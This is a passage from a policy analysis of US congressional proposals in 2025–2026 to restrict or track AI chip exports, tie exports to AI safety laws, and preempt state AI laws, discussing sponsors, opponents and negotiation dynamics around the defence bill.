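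The four cases are all well known and have fairly clear endings, so they leave out proposals that failed before getting much attention. All four are American, and they span more than 40 years in which the parties in Congress and the balance between Congress and the President changed. They are better for finding ways a condition can fail than for estimating how often conditions succeed.

### Where AI resembles these cases

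Nuclear exports are the closest match for AI chips. Both have civilian and military uses, and Washington wants to know what happens to both after delivery. The United States is in a stronger position than it was with reactors in 1978, because its companies control chip design. But the nuclear condition relied on an existing inspection agency. An AI version of full safeguards would require anyone who buys American chips to let inspectors into all their large data centres, including those that run on Chinese chips. No international body has the authority and staff to do this. AI models would also be harder to track than uranium, because someone can copy a model and send it abroad without moving anything out of the building.

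Like key recovery, location verification for chips would require foreign customers to accept a feature that mainly serves the American government. It is less intrusive, because knowing where a chip is does not reveal what the customer computes on it, but customers might still suspect a backdoor. They would have fewer alternative suppliers than in the 1990s, when a foreign company could compete by writing software. Advanced chips require factories and equipment that few countries have.

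The device law is the most encouraging precedent for safety terms in government AI contracts. An agency that requires human oversight of an AI system protects its own work, just as an agency that buys a secure camera protects its own network. NIST could also help write AI standards. But experts agree much less about how to show that an AI model will behave safely than about how to secure a camera. A law that leaves the details to NIST might therefore postpone the hardest dispute until after the vote.

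An AI company that accepts strict terms is unlikely to face a boycott like the one against Smith & Wesson, because few of its customers see safety testing as a threat to their rights. It could still lose business if its rivals refuse the terms and sell faster or cheaper systems. Smith & Wesson was especially exposed because the gun code was voluntary and nobody else signed it. A clause that every bidder must accept, such as the one GSA introduced for language models, spreads the burden across all of them, so opponents can't single out one company to punish.

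## Chip-security bills in Congress, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026 Congress considered five bills that would restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, or help officials catch people who break the existing rules. None had become law by the start of December 2026, but three were close. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the three to the defence policy bill (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027, according to the journalist Maggie Eastland, citing people familiar with the negotiations. A year earlier, negotiators had dropped a similar bill from the NDAA at the same stage.

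| Bill | What it would do | Partner goal | Main opponents | Vehicle | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China and other rivals | Domestic supply | Nvidia, the White House | NDAA for fiscal 2026 | Dropped in December 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and other rivals for a period, give Congress more oversight of chip exports, and limit remote access | Limiting China's computing power | Nvidia, White House adviser David Sacks, trade associations | NDAA for fiscal 2027 | Cleared for the final text, not enacted |
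| Chip Security Act | Require checks that can reveal whether someone has diverted an exported chip | Stopping smuggling, easier exports to allies | Nvidia, trade associations | NDAA for fiscal 2027 | Cleared for the final text, not enacted |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, or put their companies under American controls | Slowing China's chip industry | Trade associations, the Dutch government | NDAA for fiscal 2027 | Cleared for the final text, not enacted |
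| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Pay people who report illegal chip exports | Enforcing existing controls | None prominent | Separate bill | Passed the Senate in May 2026 and went to the House |

Of these bills, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would place the smallest burden on companies that obey the law. Republican Senator Mike Rounds introduced it with Democratic Senator Mark Warner as co-sponsor. According to the news report *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure website for tips and would have to investigate a credible tip within 60 days. People whose original information led to a penalty could receive 10 to 30% of the fines. The Senate passed the act as a standalone bill, which suggests that a low-cost enforcement measure with no organised opponent doesn't need to be attached to a must-pass bill, at least in that chamber.

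### The GAIN AI Act and the appeal to domestic supply

The other bills rely mainly on rivalry with China. The GAIN AI Act, which Republican Senator Jim Banks introduced in August 2025, also relied on a shortage at home. Its premise was that demand for advanced AI chips "far exceeds the supply", as Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025) quotes it, so that American firms waited months while chipmakers sold to countries under a US arms embargo. To get an export licence, a chipmaker would have had to certify four things, according to Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips*:

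1. It had offered the chips to American customers first.
2. It had no backlog of American orders, and the export was not expected to create one.
3. The foreign buyer was not getting a better price or better terms.
4. The foreign buyer would not use the chips to compete with American companies outside its own home market.

Under the second condition, a backlog of small American orders might have delayed a large sale to China, which helps explain why Nvidia fought the bill so hard.

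On 9 October 2025, the Senate voted 77 to 20 to pass its version of the NDAA, which included the GAIN AI Act (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). The vote was on the whole defence bill, so it doesn't show how many senators wanted the chip rule. In the House, Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi proposed a similar measure, but it never got a floor vote. Only the Senate's bill therefore contained the rule when negotiations between the chambers began.

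They dropped the bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. At a later hearing, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. The figure comes from an opponent of the company.

The negotiators kept other restrictions aimed at China. The NDAA that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025 extended limits on American investment in Chinese technology, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026). Scott had championed those limits, as Fox Business' *Scott pushes 'aggressive posture against China'* reports. The limits built on an existing Treasury Department programme, which probably made them easier to accept than a new obligation on the country's most valuable chipmaker.

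Domestic supply was also a weaker partner goal than it looked, because opponents could deny that there was much of a shortage, and they did. If chipmakers had caught up with American demand, the rule would have lost its main justification. Yet the idea survived after Congress dropped the bill. In a press release, the Office of Senator Jim Banks pointed out that the Commerce Department used the bill's core principles weeks later in the January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 chip.

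### How the Chip Security Act would work

An exporter can sell chips legally to a buyer in Malaysia, who then ships them to China. BIS may never find out, because it has no routine way to see where the chips are after delivery. The Chip Security Act is meant to give it one.

The most recent full text available is dated 28 June 2026. Republican Representative Bill Huizenga submitted it to the House Rules Committee as an addition to the NDAA, and it appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Negotiators may have changed it since. It sets out the following steps:

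1. On the day the Act becomes law, the Commerce Department begins a study of ways to detect diversion, including what each would cost. It must consult chip companies, security experts and the public.
2. Within 210 days, it tells Congress which methods it plans to propose.
3. Within 270 days, it publishes a proposed rule and asks for comments.
4. Within a year, it issues the final rule. Advanced data-centre chips sent abroad must then be secured by a method that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or another that the Commerce Secretary names.
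5. Within two years, and then every year for three years, it assesses whether stronger methods are worth adding. It may make them compulsory up to two years after an assessment.

This is a tight schedule. The department would have 60 days to turn its report into a proposed rule, and another 95 days to collect comments, respond to them and finish the rule.

The department could accept several methods and vary them by region or company. One is an on-site audit, in which an inspector counts the chips at the approved address. The inspector would discover missing chips only at the next visit. Another is a regular statement from a company that all its chips are accounted for. Only an American company, its subsidiary or another firm the department considers reliable could give one. An American company would also have to show that it kept continuous control of the chips, including their repair and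 disposal. This method would suit a large American cloud provider with data centres abroad, but it depends on the provider keeping honest records.

A third method is to ping the chip from a trusted server in a known place and time the reply from the chip's software. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in mainland China, which is farther away. A smuggler can make the chip seem more distant by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer unless another machine near the server impersonates the chip.

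The Act would not direct the department to require a "kill switch" that lets someone disable a chip remotely, or any physical change to the chip. Chips inside the United States would be exempt. The department could waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. To issue a waiver, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

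None of the three named methods shows who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents computing power from an approved data centre in Malaysia, the chips stay where they should be and so pass every check. The AI OVERWATCH Act and BIS's November rule address this by restricting remote access.

### What the sponsors changed

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the first version of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in May 2025. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require exporters to equip every covered chip with location verification. Exporters would also have had to report credible information that a chip had been moved, passed to another user or tampered with.

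Most of the softening came within four months. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July, extended the deadline to a year. It also allowed audits and company statements as alternatives to pings, and added the language on kill switches and a waiver. An August draft, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), kept these changes.

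The June 2026 text loosened the requirements further. It said the final rule "may" require exporters to report, which made that duty optional. It also permitted the department to impose any improvements it identified, which the August draft had required. The basic requirement became less specific, since a method now had to reveal illegal diversion but no longer had to verify a chip's location.

Some changes made the bill stronger. The 2025 versions let the department demand information for its record of exported chips only from companies that held a licence or other authorisation. The June 2026 text let it demand that information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding the chips. Notice of a waiver increased from 7 days to 30.

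The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The softer terms may have helped, but the committee often votes unanimously on export controls. In April it approved two other bills 44 to 0, one on how departments settle licence disputes and one on the list of restricted foreign companies, according to a committee record from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026).

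The longer deadline and choice of methods did not win over the industry. In September 2026 a group of trade associations was still asking congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the NDAA. The sponsors may have cared more about reassuring legislators who would listen to the chip companies than about winning the companies' consent.

Sponsors revised the other two bills as well. By July 2026 they had shortened the AI OVERWATCH Act's ban on chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation more advanced than the H200, from two years to 18 months. This is according to *Tech* (2026), a news report reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. The later *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version with a permanent ban on the most advanced chips, while Eastland, writing a few days after that, says the ban lasts at least 18 months.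 Only the final text of the NDAA can settle this, and Congress had not released it when Eastland wrote.

An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have stopped companies such as the Dutch firm ASML from servicing restricted machines that Chinese chipmakers already own. The softened version would let these companies service the machines with American permission. The size of this concession depends on how often officials would grant permission.

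### The case for the bills

Supporters argue that export controls accomplish little if nobody can tell where the chips end up. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military. FDD Action, a national security advocacy group, adds in its endorsement, *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), that smuggled American chips power AI models developed by Chinese companies.

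Criminal cases support the claim that smuggling is a serious problem. In November 2025, the Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals for allegedly sending chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026, the month of the 42 to 0 vote, it charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. These are accusations and estimates, and nobody knows what share of smuggled chips investigators find. But even one case worth billions of dollars would involve enough chips to matter for training AI models.

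The smuggling cases are good evidence for tracking chips and rewarding informants, but weaker evidence for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which deals mostly with legal sales. Its supporters can instead cite licensing records that Mast released in November 2026. By May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, although the Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies. At that point the suppliers had not shipped any.

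An OVERWATCH ban might not have stopped those sales, because it applies to chips of Blackwell quality, while most of the controversy over legal sales has been about the H200. Banks's office says the bill would write the administration's H200 rule into law. That would make the current limits harder for a later administration to relax, which matters to people who fear a president will trade them away. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren, the bill's co-leader in the Senate, makes this argument in Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). She wants Congress to legislate export policy rather than leave it to talks between the administration and China that include technology executives.

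The Chip Security Act also has a commercial rationale. According to its first version, better tracking could allow more countries to receive larger and faster shipments, because Washington would worry less about losing the chips. Later versions would have the Commerce Department recommend ways to relax controls on chips with such protection. This resembles the promise of reliable fuel in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 but is weaker, because the department would only have to make recommendations.

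Some AI safety groups support these measures. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation backs all three bills, and Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* presents them as a way to protect America's competitive edge. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs another advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI, expects Congress to gain more control over chip sales in a bargain with Trump. Neither group appears to have made its support conditional on a rule about testing AI models.

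### The case against

Opponents argue that restrictions give customers a reason to stop buying American technology. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former member of Congress, cites the 1998 defence bill as a precedent. That bill put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies may have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American restrictions. The former congressman voted for the measure but thinks it damaged the American satellite industry.

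He sees the same thing happening with AI chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, while American companies lost market share. Customers who build their software around Huawei's chips may be hard to win back. David Sacks opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act while the administration was promoting packages of American chips, models and software to allies. New limits on selling American technology fit poorly with a policy of getting other countries to depend on it.

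The Huawei figures don't show that American restrictions caused the growth. Beijing told Chinese companies to pause their H200 orders, and Nvidia has said that the licences granted in May attracted little interest. A Chinese government that wants its own chip industry will support Huawei whatever Congress does. The satellite comparison is also a weaker argument against the three bills together than against a ban on chip sales alone, because the MATCH Act would make it harder for China to build the factories Huawei needs. But the Act might also encourage China to develop its own chipmaking machines, so the opponents' argument still partly applies.

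Trade associations led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, made a different argument about trust. They wrote in a letter of 3 September 2026 that the Chip Security Act would strengthen the perception abroad that American products can't be trusted, and that even an impression of growing government control was harmful. Better drafting can't easily remove this kind of suspicion, which also hurt the encryption policy of the 1990s.

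The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location checks could compromise the systems the chips power, including allies' systems. The choice of methods partly answers this objection, since a customer who relies on audits needs no new software on the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association has also called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

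The MATCH Act has drawn opposition because it puts pressure on friendly governments. The Commerce and State departments would first negotiate with allies that make chipmaking equipment. If an ally did not adopt matching controls, the United States would apply its own controls to that ally's companies. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, which expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Allies that resent the pressure might cooperate less on other controls. Supporters believe that not pressing allies would be worse. The version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) starts from the premise that the United States and its allies hold their advantage in these technologies jointly, and an ally that keeps selling can undo much of the effect of the others' restrictions.

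### Why the negotiations went differently in 2026

One explanation for the bills' progress is the scandal at Nvidia. On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Huang acknowledged an affair and resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump pressed its members to do so. Beijing calls the espionage allegations unfounded.

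Sponsors of all three bills used the story to demand that the NDAA include their bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The story was useful because it combined Nvidia, China and weak enforcement in one case that voters could understand. A legislator who removed the bills at Nvidia's request in November would have had to explain why.

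But the scandal can't explain how the bills got that far. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved versions of all three. In July, more than three months before the New York Times report, senior senators put them in the manager's amendment, a large package of agreed changes to the Senate's NDAA. Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, had agreed to include the Chip Security Act, and leading members of both parties usually approve what goes into the package.

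Negotiators kept these three, although they had dropped the GAIN AI Act, which had also reached the Senate's defence bill. The White House's attitude is probably the most important difference. In late 2025 Trump was about to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, and the GAIN AI Act could have obstructed those sales. The AI OVERWATCH Act's ban covers Blackwell chips, which Trump has repeatedly said China shouldn't have, so he would give up less by accepting it.

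In November Mast revealed that the White House had added provisions to the AI OVERWATCH Act on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres. Officials also gave technical advice on the MATCH Act. The administration had not endorsed either bill, but officials who help write a bill are less likely to be planning to block it. According to Eastland, the administration usually lobbies for changes during the final negotiation, and the three bills came through it with few changes.

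The November elections gave opponents another reason to settle. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker in January 2027, promised to work to keep the chip provisions in the NDAA. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, also supported adding chip restrictions. The House's 2025 bill had contained no equivalent of the GAIN AI Act, but now the leaders of both parties in the House wanted some chip provisions in the final text.

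In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the election worsened the opponents' fall-back before the winners took office. Before November, opponents who blocked the bills could hope that the sponsors would have to start again in another divided or Republican Congress. Afterwards, they could expect a Democratic Congress, which might write harsher bills and whose leaders had promised to investigate both Nvidia and the administration. Democrats would still need four Republican senators to end debate. Those votes looked obtainable because Republicans had introduced all three bills in the Senate, but overriding a veto would be much harder.

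It is less clear that voters asked for chip controls. More than half said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. This is stronger evidence than the approval figures in earlier polls because it concerns votes. But those voters may have been thinking of electricity prices, jobs or a nearby data centre, which have little to do with China.

Nvidia also had less to lose. It had told investors to expect no revenue from China and had stopped shipping the H200 there, although it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. On 30 November it announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for American government audits.

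Fleet Intelligence weakened the industry's claim that tracking might be infeasible. It might also help Nvidia shape the rules, because the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose software-based checks, and the department may prefer a system that already exists. A company that has paid for tracking has some reason to want its competitors to pay for it too. Nvidia made the announcement three days before Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee, so it may equally have been trying to show that a law was unnecessary. It continued to lobby against curbs on remote access, according to a report in November.

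Large AI developers did not provide the commercial support for a "bootleggers and Baptists" coalition behind the bills. Anthropic was the notable exception to the industry's lobbying against them. OpenAI and Google belong to the trade association that led the September letter, though membership doesn't prove that either company agreed with all of it. Perhaps they did not want to set a precedent for government control of their own products, or to anger their main chip supplier.

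These explanations are hard to separate because most of the events behind them happened within five weeks of each other. But the bills already had broad support by July, before the scandal, so the scandal cannot be why Congress turned against Nvidia. The scandal and the election then made the bills riskier to remove.

Before any of the bills becomes law, both chambers must pass the final NDAA and Trump must sign it. The NDAA has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reported that the text might appear within days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump will have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants higher defence spending and money for the Iran war. Steinhauser, who advocates for the measures, put the chance that at least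 a couple of them pass at up to 65%. Scott's decision came after that estimate and probably raised the odds.

### Did anyone ask for a model-safety condition?

Based on their published versions or reporting on the negotiations, none of the five bills would require anyone to test, restrain or monitor an AI model. A buyer could pass every check and still train a dangerous system, as long as the chips were in a permitted country and used by permitted people.

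One line in Cotton's original Chip Security Act came closer to a safety condition than anything else in any version. It only required the Commerce Department to study "workload verification methods", which check what kind of computation a chip is doing. Such methods might one day show whether a data centre is training a very large model, and a government could use them to enforce a safety rule. But Cotton's bill included them as a way to prevent unauthorised use of chips. The sponsors had removed the line by August 2025, along with a study of ways to change how stolen chips work. This suggests that they were avoiding anything that might look like surveillance or remote control.

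Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Banks submitted a separate amendment to the fiscal 2027 NDAA on collaboration against AI security risks. The Congressional Record lists it as "ordered to lie on the table", which means that senators had not rejected it and could take it up later. Its title does not mention chip exports.

There is no sign that anyone formally proposed a model-safety condition on chip exports, so Congress doesn't seem to have refused one. The 100-vote example suggests safety groups that already want chip controls have little to bargain with, which may explain why no one proposed it. A testing rule could also have given the trade associations another argument against bills they were already fighting.

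Members interested in how AI models behave pursued that interest in other bills. For example, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act in November to expand reporting of safety incidents and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Attaching her proposals to the chip bills, which had strong support from both parties, might have helped her, but it could also have reduced Republican support for those bills. Nobody tried it, so the chip bills provide no direct evidence on whether such a package would pass.

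If the NDAA becomes law with the three bills in it, security-minded members will have most of what they wanted on chips, and safety supporters will have less to trade. A temporary ban would give safety supporters another chance to trade, because the ban's backers would need votes to renew it. An 18-month ban enacted around the end of 2026 could expire in mid-2028.

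## Proposals that tie exports or federal money to AI laws

Nobody tried to add a model-safety condition to the chip bills during the defence negotiations, but Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, introduced a separate bill in March 2026 that would tie chip exports to AI laws. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) would stop American chips from going to AI data centres in any country without laws on AI safety, workers and the environment. The condition applies to the buyer's government, so even a careful company could not buy the chips if its country's laws were too weak.

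### How the export ban would work

The ban takes its standard from the other half of the bill, a freeze on building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States. Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), construction could not start or continue until Congress passed laws to ensure eight things:

1. The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, to make sure they are safe.
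2. Government policies prevent AI from displacing workers.
3. AI companies share the wealth they generate with the American people.
4. New data centres do not raise consumers' electricity bills.
5. They do not worsen climate change or harm the environment.
6. Affected communities can approve or reject them.
7. They receive no government subsidy.
8. They create union jobs with strong labour standards.

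Even then, the freeze would end only if one of those laws expressly ended it.

From the day the bill became law, the Commerce Secretary would have to ban exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage to any country without "comparable" laws. The ban would cover equipment for AI data centres and for any other large-scale training or use of AI models, including resale between foreign countries.

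The bill does not define "comparable" or name anyone to judge foreign laws. The Commerce Secretary would presumably judge them, because he must impose the ban, but the bill gives him no criteria and no power to grant a waiver. A Secretary could therefore accept weak laws to keep sales going, or set a standard so strict that almost no country's laws would meet it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 was more practical because it relied on an existing inspection agency and let the President waive the requirement.

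The United States does not have these laws either. Until Congress passed them, officials would compare foreign laws with a list of aims. A strict reading of the list would probably disqualify every country at first, including close allies. The export section also has no end date. If Congress passed its own laws and lifted the freeze, American construction would resume while the export ban continued for countries that had not passed similar laws.

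The freeze is meant to change who benefits when Congress does nothing. At present, AI companies can keep building while legislators argue about safety rules. Under the bill, the companies could not build again until a safety law passed, which would give them a strong reason to accept one. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the bill would worsen the companies' fall-back. But once the freeze was in force, its supporters might be unable to end it, because 41 senators who preferred it to any likely compromise could block the laws needed to do so.

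### The sponsors' case and their isolation

The announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), presents the export ban as a way to stop a global race to build dangerous AI. This addresses the common objection that other countries would carry on if America paused. According to the bill's findings, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have said they would favour slowing down if others did too.

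The ban would slow countries that depend on American chips, but it would not affect chips already abroad or Huawei's own chips. Existing controls limit what China can buy, so much of the new burden would fall on allies. The ban could slow Britain and Japan more than China, and some allied customers might turn to Huawei.

Few members of Congress have co-sponsored the moratorium bill. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), an unofficial bill tracker, listed no Senate co-sponsors on a page last updated on 21 April. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine co-sponsors, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). All nine are Democrats, out of more than 200 in the House. At the end of August, LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium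 Act* (2026) showed no committee action after the referrals.

Members often decline to co-sponsor bills they would vote for, so these numbers don't prove that most Democrats oppose the bill. But three House Democrats backed a very different approach in June, a draft that would regulate the largest AI developers through safety plans and audits. The Trump administration was promoting rapid AI growth. In *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, Noor judged the datacenter bill highly unlikely to pass the Senate.

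The construction freeze is the most likely reason the bill has so little support. Sanders was the first member of Congress to back a national moratorium, after more than 200 advocacy groups asked for one in December 2025. He wrote in February that people had seen the idea as "radical, fringe and Luddite". The freeze therefore had few supporters in Congress before he introduced a bill that also restricted exports.

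Local freezes have done much better. More than 100 communities had adopted one by March, according to Sanders's office. Voters also opposed data centres without AI rules by a wide margin in the AI Policy Institute's June survey. But if a town turns away a data centre, the company can build it somewhere else, while a national freeze would halt the whole industry's expansion. A legislator could therefore easily support local freezes but fear a national one.

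The export ban may also have put off some members. Congress is willing to restrict chip sales, as the unanimous committee vote for the Chip Security Act showed, but the chip bills are aimed at China and other rivals. A ban that also covers allies would cost American companies far more. There is little sign, though, that the export section drove the reaction, since Noor's report on the launch has only one sentence about it.

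It is harder to tell how the package's breadth affects its support. A Republican who wants the government to review AI products might reject the union-labour requirement, and a Democrat who likes both might doubt that Congress could agree on all eight conditions. Noor names Representatives Maxwell Frost and Pramila Jayapal among the progressives becoming more open to a moratorium, yet neither was an original co-sponsor of the House bill. They may have disliked another part of the bill, or they may not have signed in time.

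The freeze alone could have put off potential supporters, so the bill's failure to advance is very weak evidence about whether Congress would accept a narrower condition, such as export licences only for countries that require safety tests. A bill with only the export condition would be a much better test.

### Broadband money for states that did not enforce AI laws

In 2025 the Senate voted on a condition that would have rewarded states for having fewer AI laws. The House had put a ten-year ban on state AI laws in President Trump's budget bill. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal money. The Senate version would only have kept states that regulated AI from using a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure (Insurance Journal, 2025). The money would have come through BEAD, an existing $42.45 billion programme of grants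 for internet access.

Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reports that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, thought the condition could apply to the whole $42.45 billion, which Cruz denied. An equal split among 50 states would give each $10 million from the new fund, or about $849 million from the whole programme. A large state had little reason to give up its AI laws under Cruz's reading, but under Cantwell's, states could lose grants they were already counting on.

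Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee who opposed the ban. The compromise, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2025), shortened the ban to five years and let states keep enforcing general laws, including those on children's online safety, if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. It also let the Commerce Department take back grants from a state that accepted any of the new money and then broke the terms. That clause was not limited to the new money, which gives Cantwell's warning some support.

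A state could have avoided the risk by refusing the new fund, but Cantwell argued that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could force states to take it. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, she also said the compromise did nothing to protect children. Its child-safety exception only preserved some state laws, which companies could have challenged in court as too burdensome.

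Blackburn abandoned the deal a few hours before the vote. She and Cantwell offered an amendment that only removed section 40012, which contained the original condition. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 early on 1 July. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote to keep the condition.

The margin greatly overstates how many senators opposed the idea. Cruz must have voted to remove his own provision, though moments earlier he had told the Senate that the compromise would have passed easily and that Trump had called it "terrific". He had also suggested an unrecorded voice vote because many colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter, but Blackburn asked for a roll call. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed the condition, so four Republicans were enough to defeat it. Once its defeat was clear, the other Republicans had little reason to defend it on the record.

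Some Republicans opposed the ban on state AI laws because they valued their own states' laws and worried about popular internet grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Tying the ban to broadband money therefore gave some senators a second reason to oppose it. Republican opponents were also concerned about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

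The budget bill's importance did not protect the condition, because senators could remove it without risking votes for the bill. Blackburn ended her speech by urging colleagues to vote for both her amendment and the bill. The rider in the earlier defence-bill example had the same weakness.

Trump and House Republican leaders tried again to ban state AI laws in November 2025, this time through the defence bill for fiscal 2026, as Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reports. That attempt also failed, so the bill lost both a restriction on chip exports and a ban on state AI laws. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some existing broadband money. He could attach this condition without another vote, although the privacy group EPIC disputes his authority to override state AI laws this way.

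### Offers to trade state laws for federal rules

Companies still wanted a law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It estimated that overriding such laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of that figure is extra tax revenue, which the association calculated by assuming faster AI adoption.

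The failed compromise with Cruz had offered exceptions for some state laws. In 2026, Republicans and Democrats began offering new federal rules as well.

| Offer | State laws that Congress would override | What it would provide in return | Author |
|---|---|---|---|
| National framework, March | Laws on AI development, and penalties on developers for other people's misuse | Measures on child protection, electricity costs and censorship | White House |
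| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, March | Only laws that conflict with the Act | Online protections for children, liability for copying a person's voice or likeness, audits for political bias | Blackburn |
| Great American AI Act, June | Laws on how companies develop AI models, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports and audits every six months | Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
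| FRONTIER Act, July | New duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Federal duties on the same subjects | Obernolte and Trahan |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Broader federal duties | Trahan |

Under the White House's AI framework, states could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). House Republican leaders endorsed the framework, but a bill would also need Democratic votes in the Senate. In the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026), one observer called the framework an attempt to build "a larger tent". Josh Gottheimer, a moderate House Democrat, criticised the framework for failing to hold AI companies accountable.

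Blackburn's draft was more generous to the states and put child safety at the centre. According to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, it incorporated two existing bipartisan bills, the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act. These would add federal protections, whereas her abandoned deal with Cruz had only spared some state protections. But both bills concern harm to users and performers, and neither requires developers to test models for dangerous abilities.

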